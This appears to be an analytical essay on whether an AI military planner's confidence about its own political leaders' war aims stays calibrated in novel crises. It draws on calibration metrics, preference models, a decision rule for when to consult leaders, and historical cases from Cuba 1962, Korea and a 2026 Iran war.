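# Can an AI War Planner's Confidence About Leaders' Aims Be Trusted in an Unprecedented Crisis?

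## What the planner must know about its leaders, and what calibration means

Military planning turns a political purpose into a plan for using force. Staff officers do most of this work today, but several countries and defence companies are developing AI systems that read orders and intelligence, generate possible courses of action, test them in simulated battles and recommend one. Such a planner needs data on terrain, weapons and the enemy, as well as some model of what its own political leaders want from the war and what they would refuse to sacrifice for it. Leaders seldom write this down in full, so the planner would have to infer much of it from their past words and actions, and judge how confident to be in the inference. Nobody has publicly tested whether that confidence stays accurate in a novel crisis, one that differs from everything in the training record in ways that affect what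 leaders want. The available evidence comes from history, theory, experiments on other machine-learning systems, attempts to predict individual people, and simulated crises.

The leaders in question are the planner's own. Intelligence services have long experience of predicting foreign leaders, and Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns that forecasts of an adversary based on past experience cannot anticipate unconventional or irrational behaviour. A model of one's own leaders has the same weakness. But a foreign leader has reasons to deceive, and a planning staff usually cannot ask him about his aims, whereas designers can build a planner that stops and asks its own leaders. Evidence about foreign leaders is therefore useful only as a comparison.

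### What orders leave out

According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, joint planning in American doctrine gives the President and the Secretary of Defense options and translates national guidance into specific activities and a military end state. Commanders pass guidance down the chain largely as "commander's intent". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), drawing on Australian doctrine, describes this as a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act sensibly without further orders.

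A machine could read such a statement. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a South Korean design with four steps: analyse the mission, develop courses of action, compare them in a wargame, and select one. In the first step, a language model reads the operation order and extracts the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, the tasks they assigned, and the further tasks these imply. Park et al. want this step to be the most precise, because misreading the mission makes flawed plans much more likely.

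However, reading the order reveals only what somebody wrote in it. The constraint in their sample analysis is a river, and they compare plans on criteria such as probability of success and expected damage. They leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. That limit is sensible for a battalion with a hill and a road to secure, but it doesn't work for a system that plans whole campaigns, where the decisions to cross a border, bomb a capital or stop fighting are political.

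Leaders could write fuller orders, but they often don't yet know what to put in them. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Doctrine assumes a president will specify the end state before detailed planning begins, but the president cannot choose an end state before learning the costs, risks and benefits of each option. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) likewise describes political decisions as dependent on information about commitment, cost and risk.

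Scholars disagree about whether political leaders should set objectives before the military develops options. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked General Colin Powell for military options, but Powell wanted the political objectives first. Vego (2025), in *Determining Political Objectives*, thinks Powell was right. Davidson and colleagues see the military's expectation of early, detailed guidance as a source of the trouble and argue for a back-and-forth between leaders and planners. Either way, planning often has to start before the complete aim exists, on paper or in a leader's head.

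Leaders also have political reasons for silence. Vego writes that they often refuse to put ideas on paper because opponents could use the document against them if things go wrong, and because they want to be free to change or abandon a course of action. Betts (2001), in *The Trouble with Strategy*, adds that politicians keep divergent interests satisfied by avoiding difficult commitments until they have to make them. A complete ranking of war aims would show some of those interests that they had lost. So leaders may issue an order that lists several objectives without specifying which takes priority when two conflict.

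In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes how language models handled this gap. His team used models including Anthropic's Claude in live campaign planning. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's mission, but each was wrong somewhere, usually because it placed one of the command's roles beneath another. He thinks better data would not have helped, because an authority decides which objective comes first, and analysis cannot discover that priority.

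This is a serious objection to trying to learn leaders' aims at all, though it would not rule out a modest version of the idea.

Leaders' past decisions show how they ranked their objectives, and a model can use those decisions to forecast the next ranking. The forecast does not have the leaders' authority, and they can still choose a different ranking.

It is even harder to tell from an order what leaders would refuse to do. Vego quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's statement in March 1964 that the American aim in Vietnam was an independent non-communist South Vietnam, which is about as clear as war aims get. Betts writes that the United States could in theory have won by sending a million troops, occupying the North, imprisoning or killing the communist cadre and their sympathisers, and destroying every uncooperative village. Only a few fanatics considered this, because what it required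 was unacceptable. A planner that scored plans by McNamara's sentence alone might rank it first. Human officers fill such gaps from shared background and conversation. Course slides in Joint Staff J7's *Introduction and Course Overview* advise senior officers to maintain a continuous strategic dialogue and to stay aligned as conditions change. A machine would have to get the same knowledge from data.

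### Three possible aims

Suppose a hostile state seizes a province of an allied country, and the planner's leaders order a campaign to push the invaders back. At least three aims fit that order:

- **Restore the previous situation.** The ally recovers its province and the fighting stops at the old border. Britain had an aim of this sort in the Falklands in 1982.
- **Force a settlement.** Military pressure brings the enemy to negotiate, perhaps over terms that leave it something. Vego gives the example of Anwar Sadat, who went to war in 1973 to open the way to negotiations rather than to recover the territory Egypt had lost.
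- **Remove the hostile government.** The United States pursued this aim in Iraq in 2003.

The early days of the campaign might look the same under all three aims, but later the plans differ in how far to advance, what to spare and when to stop. Suppose the planner starts with probabilities of 70% for restoration, 20% for a settlement and 10% for removal.

Numbers like these could come from leaders' statements, their past decisions and their choices in exercises. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat such evidence with a single mathematical model, which they developed for robots. The model treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options by a person who tends to pick what scores well by their own standards. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the option's score and $\beta$ measures how reliably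 the person picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best option.

This approach treats a past campaign as a choice from all the campaigns the leaders could have ordered. It treats a statement as a choice of words, which the modeller has to translate into the outcomes that would satisfy the statement. Halting an operation is also evidence of what leaders want. When a person switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do, and a president's veto of a strike would support the same inference.

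A leader's options are often implicit, and a modeller may get them wrong. If a president settled because the army had no reserves left, a model without data on the reserves will infer that the president favours settlements.

Exercises can avoid some of this by presenting leaders with two outcomes and recording which they prefer. The usual formula for such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, also uses:

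$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two outcomes. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The formula follows from the rule of Jeon and co-authors for two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The result is a preference model, the kind of model developers use to tune chatbots to human ratings. It returns a probability for any pair of outcomes, including pairs unlike any in its training data.

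The planner can use Bayes's rule to update its probabilities when a leader makes a statement. Suppose the head of government promises in a speech to restore the old border and, going by the record, leaders who want restoration are 14 times as likely to give such a speech as leaders with either of the other aims. The weight on restoration grows 14-fold relative to the others, and the planner's probabilities move from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 97%, 2% and 1%.

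Researchers have begun to fit AI systems to particular decision-makers in other fields. The US defence research agency DARPA funds some of this work through its In the Moment project, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). *ALIGN* (2025) uses prompts to steer a language model towards attributes such as fairness or risk aversion in medical triage. In one example, the unsteered model treats an injured thief first because his injuries are worse, but when steered towards "moral desert" it first treats the person who tried to stop him. The experimenter specifies the attribute in *ALIGN*, whereas a war planner would have to work out the leaders' values from a patchy record and estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

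### Calibration

A planner's 97% confidence in a prediction is useful only if such predictions come true about 97% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a planner makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 90 prove correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 prove correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error summarises such gaps over all levels of confidence. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and takes an average weighted by group size:

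$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. Add to the 100 predictions above another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 prove correct. The new group has no gap, so the overall error is 0.1.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If leaders wanted restoration in 70% of past crises, a system that answered "restoration, 70%" every time would be perfectly calibrated on that record but little help in any particular crisis. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures accuracy. It separately counts confident errors, in which a model ranks two answers wrongly even though its ranges for their scores do not overlap. These would be the worst errors a planner could make, because nothing in its output would prompt anyone to check.

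An average can also hide overconfidence in novel crises. Suppose a planner makes all its claims at 97% confidence. Familiar crises supply 95% of the test cases, and the planner is right in 97% of them. In novel crises it is right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 96.15% and its expected calibration error is under 0.01, which looks excellent.

There are probably too few novel crises to expose the problem by testing the planner only on them. If the cases are independent, a planner with a true accuracy of 80% would still get ten out of ten right about 11% of the time.

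### Missing evidence and chance

Two planners can report the same probability for different reasons. One may have data on very few relevant decisions. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of evidence and more evidence could reduce it. The other may have a long record of a cabinet so evenly divided that its choice depends on who attends the meeting. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance variation, and a longer record would only make the estimate of that variation more precise.

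A single probability does not distinguish them, so *RewardUQ* studies models that put a range around each score. If restoration scores 2 and a settlement scores 1, the probability that restoration is preferred is 73%. If each score could be off by 0.5 in either direction, that probability could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. If each could be off by only 0.1, the range is 69% to 77%. A common way to estimate the uncertainty in the scores is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

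Leaders who have not made up their minds don't fit neatly into this division. More evidence would reduce the planner's uncertainty, but that evidence doesn't exist yet, and a bigger archive of old decisions won't supply it. Showing the leaders options with estimated costs might produce it, because leaders often settle on an aim that way.

### New circumstances and changed aims

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. It can take two forms for a planner. Here $x$ denotes the circumstances of a crisis and $y$ denotes what the leaders want in it.

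With **new circumstances**, the circumstances $x$ are unlike any in the record, but the relation between circumstances and aims, $P(y \mid x)$, is the same as before. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. For example, the leaders may always have been willing to fight for an ally's territory unless the war risked a nuclear exchange, but no earlier opponent had nuclear weapons. Their rule hasn't changed, but the record contains no case that would reveal the exception.

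**Changed aims** alter $P(y \mid x)$ itself, which researchers call concept shift. The seizure of the province might resemble earlier seizures in every respect the planner records, even though the leaders have concluded that no agreement with this neighbour will ever hold and now want its government gone.

The distinction between unfamiliar circumstances and changed aims matters for any flag, meaning a signal that the planner's model of leaders' aims should not be relied on in the present case. Software can detect unfamiliar circumstances by comparing a new crisis with the record, but it may miss a change in aims because the circumstances can still look familiar. More data helps when aims are stable, since old decisions remain valid evidence and exercises could fill some of the gaps in advance. If the aims have changed, adding more old decisions makes the model more confident in the wrong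 answer. Conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the true one, is open to the same doubt because its guarantee depends on how the new case relates to the old ones.

In a real war it may be hard to tell whether a leader's aims have changed or only the circumstances. Clausewitz held that a state must give up its object once the effort exceeds the object's value, in a passage that both Vego and Betts quote. A leader who drops restoration for a settlement as casualties mount may be making the same trade-off as before, but in new circumstances, with losses higher than any in the record. Aims have changed, in the sense used here, only if the leader would now accept greater or smaller losses for the same result. Betts thinks war commonly works in a circle, in which battlefield events change strategy and strategy changes political objectives,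 so both kinds of shift could well appear in one campaign.

### When to ask and when to act

Calibration matters because it determines when the planner should consult its leaders. Suppose asking carries a loss of 1 unit, for the delay and the demand on their attention, and acting on the wrong aim carries a loss of 20. If the planner's chance of error is $p$, acting without asking has an expected loss of $20p$. Asking is better when $20p > 1$, that is, when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

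At the start of the example, the planner puts 70% on restoration and should clearly ask. After the speech, its stated confidence is 97%, so it acts without asking, with an expected loss of $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$. Suppose that claims made with 97% confidence are right only 80% of the time in novel crises. The planner still calculates an expected loss of 0.6, but the true figure is $20 \times 0.2 = 4$, four times the loss from asking.

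A single wrong estimate could cause an error of this size. The 97% rested on the estimate that a speech promising the old border is 14 times as likely from leaders who want to restore that border as from leaders who want the hostile government gone. In a new kind of crisis, leaders who privately want the government gone might give the same speech to hold a coalition together. If the true ratio is about 1.7, the planner should be only about 80% confident that the leaders want restoration.

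Underconfidence also causes losses, though smaller ones with these numbers. A planner that states 90% when it is right 97% of the time will ask, which loses 1, when acting would have lost 0.6 on average. Its extra loss is 0.4 each time, compared with 3 for the overconfident planner.

The threshold for asking depends on how large a loss would follow from acting on the wrong aim and how large a loss would follow from asking. If acting on the wrong aim means a loss of 100, the planner should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 1%, so even a well-calibrated confidence of 97% is too low to act on. If that loss is 20 but communications are failing and asking means a loss of 4, the threshold rises to 20%, and the overconfident planner does no better or worse on average by acting than by asking.

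The calculation also assumes that leaders can answer. If they have settled on an aim only half the time, and the planner otherwise goes ahead with its best guess, the threshold for asking doubles from an error rate of 5% to 10%. At a true error rate of 20%, asking is still better, with an expected loss of 3 compared with 4 for going ahead without asking.

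## Case evidence: how leaders' aims have changed during crises

An AI planner can be right or wrong about its leaders' aims only if they have aims. If the leaders have a fixed ranking of outcomes but don't disclose it, a longer record should help the planner infer it more accurately. If the ranking forms or changes during a crisis, the planner may describe the leaders' aims accurately at one point and be wrong a few days later. Tapes, minutes and telegrams let historians follow a few leaders closely enough to see which of these happened.

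### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had already issued a public warning on 4 September. His brother Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, later wrote that he had suggested a statement that day that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles on the island.

Kennedy secretly taped his first meeting on the Cuban missile crisis, on the morning of 16 October 1962. In the JFK Library transcript, he lists three options: a strike on the missile bases, a wider strike that includes airfields and air defences, and both of these together with a blockade. His brother adds invasion. Towards the end, the president says "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles" and describes that much as certain. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asks whether he has definitely decided against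 a political approach, and somebody, probably General Maxwell Taylor, answers that they will develop both. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (University of Virginia Press) says the Pentagon was then to analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion.

Kennedy never ordered the air strike. On 20 October he chose a blockade instead, which he announced two days later. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and privately assured him that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported on 30 October that the president had confirmed the understanding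 about Turkey, on condition that nobody mention its connection with Cuba.

A planner trained on everything Kennedy had said by the end of that first meeting would have correctly predicted that he would insist on getting the missiles out of Cuba, which he wanted throughout. It would have put the probability of an air strike close to 100%. It would probably have given very little weight to a deal over an ally's missiles, although Kennedy accepted as early as 20 October that he might have to give them up if Moscow raised the subject.

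Much of this was a change of method. Taylor told Kennedy on the first morning that a strike would never destroy all the missiles, which gave a president who wanted them gone a good reason to look for another way. The planner's error about the air strike was therefore mostly about means. Its error about Turkey was more serious, because it would have misjudged how much Kennedy was willing to concede.

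The list of options also changed. On the first morning, Kennedy thought of a blockade as an addition to air strikes. That evening, according to the second JFK Library transcript, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described a blockade with open surveillance as a course they had not yet discussed. A planner that applied the choice model of Jeon and colleagues to Kennedy's words that morning would have compared the strike with the wrong alternatives.

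The same evening, McNamara told the group that he thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. Kennedy more or less agreed that they made little difference, since the Soviets could already destroy the United States, and remarked that last month he should have said "that we don't care". But because he had warned in September that the United States would not allow the missiles, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. The warning had therefore helped to create the aim it stated. A model that treats every statement as a measurement of an existing preference would fail to account for this effect, and for the possibility that a leader may regret the statement.

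Because the bargain was secret, the American public account for years was that Kennedy had stood firm and traded nothing but a promise not to invade. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that Khrushchev's posthumous memoirs mentioned the secret promise in 1974. Theodore Sorensen, the Kennedy aide who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, acknowledged only in 1989 that he had cut an explicit reference to it. A planner trained on the public account would have underestimated, with some confidence, what a president will give up.

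### Korea, 1950–51

The United States changed its objective in the Korean War twice within a year. The prewar record would have misled a planner even about whether it would fight. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left Korea out. When North Korea invaded on 25 June, President Harry Truman decided within days to fight.

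He began with a limited aim. On 27 June the UN Security Council called on members to help repel the attack and restore peace in the area, and two days later Acheson said publicly that American action was solely meant to return South Korea to its position before the invasion. A planner given this speech would have assigned nearly all its probability to restoration, as in the example of the seized province.

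By October American troops were north of the old border, the 38th parallel. On 11 September Truman had approved a National Security Council paper, NSC 81/1, which allowed operations in the north under certain conditions. General Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon on 15 September broke the North Korean army, and on 7 October the UN General Assembly endorsed steps towards a unified, independent and democratic Korea. Chinese forces attacked in strength in late November and drove the Americans back south. In May 1951 Truman approved NSC 48/5, which kept unification as an ultimate objective to pursue by political means but made an armistice the immediate objective. Armistice talks began on 10 July.

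| Date of the question | American military objective | Prediction from Acheson's speech of 29 June 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | Restore South Korea | Right |
| October 1950 | Destroy the North Korean army and unify the country | Wrong |
| July 1951 | Armistice near the existing front | Roughly right |

The score for a single prediction thus depends on when an evaluator checks it. A planner's prediction that "the leaders want restoration, 97%" can't be tested until it includes a date. If the planner makes only that prediction and the evaluator checks it when the war ends, Korea counts as a success. But a campaign planned on that prediction in October 1950 would have stopped at the 38th parallel, which the president had decided to cross.

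These events are consistent with Truman's aims never having changed. American policy had favoured a unified Korea since before the war, and NSC 81/1 allowed an advance only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent major forces into the north, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose the operation militarily. On this reading, Truman applied one rule, roughly "unify Korea if it does not mean a larger war", to three sets of circumstances. In the previous section's terms, this would be a case of new circumstances with stable aims.

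I find that explanation attractive but too neat.

On 3 October 1950, before American troops crossed the 38th parallel in force, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if they did. A planner trained on NSC 81/1 that applied it literally would have recommended a halt, because the warning met the document's condition for stopping. Washington treated the warning as a bluff and went ahead. Either the limit was less firm than it looked on paper, or success at Inchon had made leaders more willing to discount the danger. A planner cannot easily tell which from one case, and it would have been too confident in the written limit either way.

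During the Korean War, Truman also adopted an aim that nobody had in 1950. In 1952 he refused to send prisoners of war home against their will, and the dispute delayed an armistice for more than a year while the fighting continued. A planner could not have predicted from earlier statements about Korea how many months of war he would accept for that principle.

### Beliefs measured from speeches

Historians know how these cases ended, so they can easily read a pattern into them. Political psychologists have tried to measure leaders' beliefs with a fixed procedure called operational code analysis. Nathan Leites began this work in the early 1950s, and in 1969 Alexander George turned it into a set of questions about how a leader sees politics and thinks one should act.

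Walker, Schafer and Young (1998), in *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis*, introduced a way to answer the questions by counting verbs in public speeches. The coder separates what the speaker does from what others do, and sorts the verbs into rewards, promises and expressions of support on the cooperative side, and opposition, threats and punishments on the hostile side. The basic index is

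$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cooperative verbs} - \text{hostile verbs}}{\text{cooperative verbs} + \text{hostile verbs}}$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. It indicates how friendly the leader thinks the political world is when calculated from verbs about others, and how cooperative an approach the leader favours when calculated from verbs about the leader's own side.

Walker and colleagues studied President Jimmy Carter and found that his view of the world and his approach to political action were consistent across issues for the first three years of his term. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, his views of the Soviet Union and of others changed by statistically significant amounts, as did his approach to dealing with Moscow. His support for human rights remained steady. This pattern is worrying for an AI war planner because a test on the first three years would have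 given good reason for confidence just before the change.

Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, compared speeches from four phases of George W. Bush's career. Yamashiro (2017), in *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, reran Renshon's data and reproduced these average scores:

| Belief | Campaign, 1998–2001 | Presidency before 11 September 2001 | Six months after the attacks | January–July 2007 |
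|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of the political world | +0.37 | +0.51 | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Optimism about achieving goals | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Cooperativeness of own approach | +0.51 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| Own control over events | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Predictability of the future | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Number of speeches | 4 | 6 | 15 | 13 |

A score of +0.51 means about 76% of the verbs about others were cooperative, and +0.21 means about 61%. That is a large drop, and more than five years later the score had recovered only a little. The attacks changed Bush's view of other people much more than his beliefs about how politics works. His sense of how predictable the future was and how much he controlled events hardly changed.

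This evidence has limits. The score from before the attacks is based on only six speeches, and speechwriters draft most of a president's words. A president whose country has just lost almost 3,000 people will talk about the attackers, so the share of hostile verbs would rise even if his view of everyone else had not changed. The index also measures beliefs about the world rather than aims, and two leaders who agree that the world is hostile can still want different things from a war.

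A planner that waited for enough speeches to detect the shift would also have detected it well after the decision it needed to predict. Renshon's third phase covers six months of speeches, but American bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, less than four weeks after the 11 September attacks. The planner would do better to react to the attacks themselves, because events of that kind tend to change leaders' minds.

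Even with hindsight, scholars disagree about what some leaders wanted. The usual account of the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81 is that Carter's worldview led him to put the hostages' safety first and avoid force. May (2026) argues in *The Role of the Invasion of Afghanistan and Reputation* that international concerns deserve more weight. If historians are still revising their accounts of Carter's aims more than forty years later, a planner trained on the older histories has learned from labels that may be wrong, and no calibration test that uses the same labels will reveal any errors in them.

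### When asking creates the answer

All these cases raise the possibility that leaders work out what they want while they are deciding. Psychologists have evidence that ordinary people do this. Simon (2008) summarises a large body of research in which people are unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones and change them during a decision. In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic makes the stronger argument that people often construct a preference when asked for it.

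His main evidence is an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw pairs of bets such as these:

- **The likely bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **The big bet:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

One bet offers a likely win and the other a bigger but less likely win, and each is worth 9 chips on average. When players had to choose between them, about half took each bet. When they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each, about 88% put a higher price on the big bet. Even among those who had chosen the likely bet, 87% asked more for the big one. Slovic argues that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, whereas people choosing a bet focus more on the chances of winning. It isn't obvious that either answer shows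 a player's true preference.

In a road safety study, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would prefer the programme that saved more lives. An AI planner comparing a campaign with fewer casualties to a cheaper one could therefore get a different ranking depending on whether it asks a president to choose between them or to say how much money would make them equally attractive.

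The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals by adding money incentives and having economists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Others eventually removed them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Presidents get little of this when making decisions about war. They do have advisers and days of argument, which casino players lack, so it is unclear how far the percentages carry over. But Slovic applies his argument to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, which include those made in a novel crisis.

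If Slovic is right, asking leaders about their aims may shape the answer as well as reveal it. He quotes earlier work with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory that compares people who ask such questions to architects rather than to archaeologists uncovering what is there. The earlier rule for when to ask assumed that the answer would settle the matter. But if a planner words the question around its own best guess, its predictions may come true partly because the wording influenced the answer, and the planner would then look well calibrated.

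Designers could reduce this risk by having the planner ask leaders the same question in more than one form. If a leader chooses restoration over a settlement but then accepts terms that amount to a settlement, the leader has no firm preference yet, and that inconsistency is a better reason to flag the leader's aim as uncertain than any confidence percentage. The planner should also show leaders the options it rates as unlikely. Kennedy could not have chosen the blockade if nobody had presented it to him as a separate option.

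### What may persist

A defender of the planner could reply that these cases concern immediate objectives, and that core values and limits last longer. Carter continued to support human rights after his view of Moscow changed. Throughout the missile crisis, Kennedy wanted to get the missiles out and avoid nuclear war. Truman pursued three different objectives in Korea, but he consistently tried to avoid a general war with the Soviet Union. On this view, the planner should learn a leader's lasting values and derive the objective from them as circumstances change, as a good staff officer would.

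I think the reply is right about persistence, but it makes the planner less useful than it sounds. The aim of removing the missiles without a nuclear war was compatible with an air strike, a blockade or a trade, and some of Kennedy's advisers who shared both values favoured bombing. The ranking of these options depended on how much risk of one bad outcome the president would accept to avoid another, which a general statement of values leaves out. A planner could be justifiably 99% confident about the values and still have little basis for recommending one campaign over another.

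Limits may guide a planner better than goals, because a limit rules out some plans without requiring the planner to rank the rest. But the Korean case shows that leaders can abandon even a limit in an approved document after a success. The planner would therefore need separate confidence figures for what leaders value, what they refuse to do and what they want next, and an evaluator would have to test each figure against its own record.

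### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump initially forecast a war of four to five weeks, but it was still unresolved six months later. Several news organisations have tracked his stated aims. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint covers the first two days. *Trump's demands for ending Iran war shift* (Liptak, Bertrand and colleagues, CNN) covers the first week, and *Trump is searching for an endgame to the Iran war* (Los Angeles Times) covers the first two weeks. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) follows his statements from March to August.

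| Date in 2026 | Stated objective or way out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Threat to attack in support of protesters in Iran | Mint |
| 28 February | Iranians should take over their government when the bombing ends | Los Angeles Times |
| 1 March | White House: end the nuclear and missile threat. Trump, hours later: Iranians should take back their country | Mint |
| 2 March | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, prevent a nuclear weapon, stop support for armed groups abroad | Scribner |
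| 6 March | "Unconditional surrender" | Liptak and colleagues |
| April | Military objectives met; reopening the Strait of Hormuz a condition for ending the war | Scribner |
| 17 June | Memorandum with Iran: end hostilities, reopen the strait, negotiate on the nuclear programme for 60 days | Scribner |
| 8 July | No more dealing with Iran | Scribner |
| 19 August | Economic warfare and isolation | Scribner |

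AP's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026) reports that reopening the Strait of Hormuz, one of the main US goals by late August, was not among Trump's original objectives. About 20% of the world's oil had passed through the strait before Iran largely closed it. AP also reports that Trump added the protection of allies in the region in March, and that the administration sometimes listed the destruction of Iran's defence industry as a separate goal and sometimes left it out.

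The White House denies that its aims were unclear, saying in a news release that the Los Angeles Times quotes that they had been clear "from the opening hours". The release listed the same objectives that Trump gave on 2 March, which concerned Iran's missiles, its navy, its support for armed groups and the prevention of a nuclear weapon. Scribner agrees that one objective has stayed constant, since Trump has insisted throughout that Iran must not obtain a nuclear weapon.

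Both accounts could be largely true. The strait was open on 27 February, so nobody had a reason to list its reopening as a war aim. If a planner had asked the president that day whether he wanted oil to keep flowing, he would surely have said yes. But the planner could not have learned from the record how he would rank the strait against his other aims once the war had closed it. The June memorandum hints at that ranking, since it called for the strait to reopen at once and left much of the nuclear question to later talks. The president's circumstances seem to have changed rather than his values, but either change would have had much the same effect on a planner still working from the list of 2 March.

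It is harder to tell whether Trump's aims changed on regime change. He may have wanted it at first and dropped it when the government survived. He may have hoped for it all along without making it a condition for ending the war. Or he may have spoken of it for an Iranian audience, while the White House and the Pentagon addressed Congress and allies. In that first week, according to Liptak and colleagues, Pentagon officials told lawmakers that the mission was narrowly about missile launchers. The statements in the table would be the same in all three cases, but the president's aims would have changed only in the first.

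Actions are often better evidence of leaders' aims than words, because they take more effort and risk. The Los Angeles Times' *What is Trump's true objective in the Iran war?* reports an analysis by two research groups that counted strikes on at least 123 headquarters, barracks and bases of Iran's paramilitary organisations. Nicholas Carl, one of the analysts, thought the campaign might be meant to weaken the government's ability to repress its people. That would fit a plan for an uprising, but also a plan to frighten the government into a deal, which the newspaper mentions as a possibility. So the targets make it more likely that Trump wanted regime change, but they do not prove it.

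Some of the stated aims depended on the president's own judgment, so no outcome on the ground could show that a prediction about them was wrong. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would be in a state of unconditional surrender when the president determined that it no longer posed a threat, whether or not Iran said so. Trump told an interviewer that he would end the war when he felt it in his bones. To measure calibration, an evaluator would have to score predictions of decisions instead, such as whether the president will accept given terms by a given date.

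The United States used AI extensively in this war, though apparently not to estimate what the president wanted. The main system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit them. In public demonstrations, operators compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven's language models answer questions and help develop courses of action, and a former Maven official said they can help analysts interpret the adversary's intent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes courses of action that include attack routes and munitions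 for strike units, and target lists that commanders can rank by strategic importance.

These accounts describe support for targeting and planning, and none mentions a model of the president's aims. The Pentagon may have undisclosed classified tools, but on the public evidence, officers still supply the purpose.

The ranking of targets by strategic importance depends on a purpose, even if nobody enters one into the software. A senior Iranian official is a valuable target if the aim is to bring down the government, but someone to spare if the aim is to negotiate with whoever remains. Trump said in interviews that the strikes had killed many of the potential leaders Washington could have worked with. A system can therefore rank every target correctly for one aim and still undermine another that the president adopts a week later.

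### How well human analysts do

A planner does not have to be perfect to be useful, so it helps to know how well calibrated people are. The best large study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very well calibrated. When they erred, they were mostly underconfident, so events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those more important to policy.

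This is encouraging. It is also somewhat surprising, because people in laboratory studies tend to become overconfident as questions get harder. Analysts may be careful because they know colleagues and superiors will read their forecasts. A planner that matched these analysts would be a reasonable tool in ordinary times.

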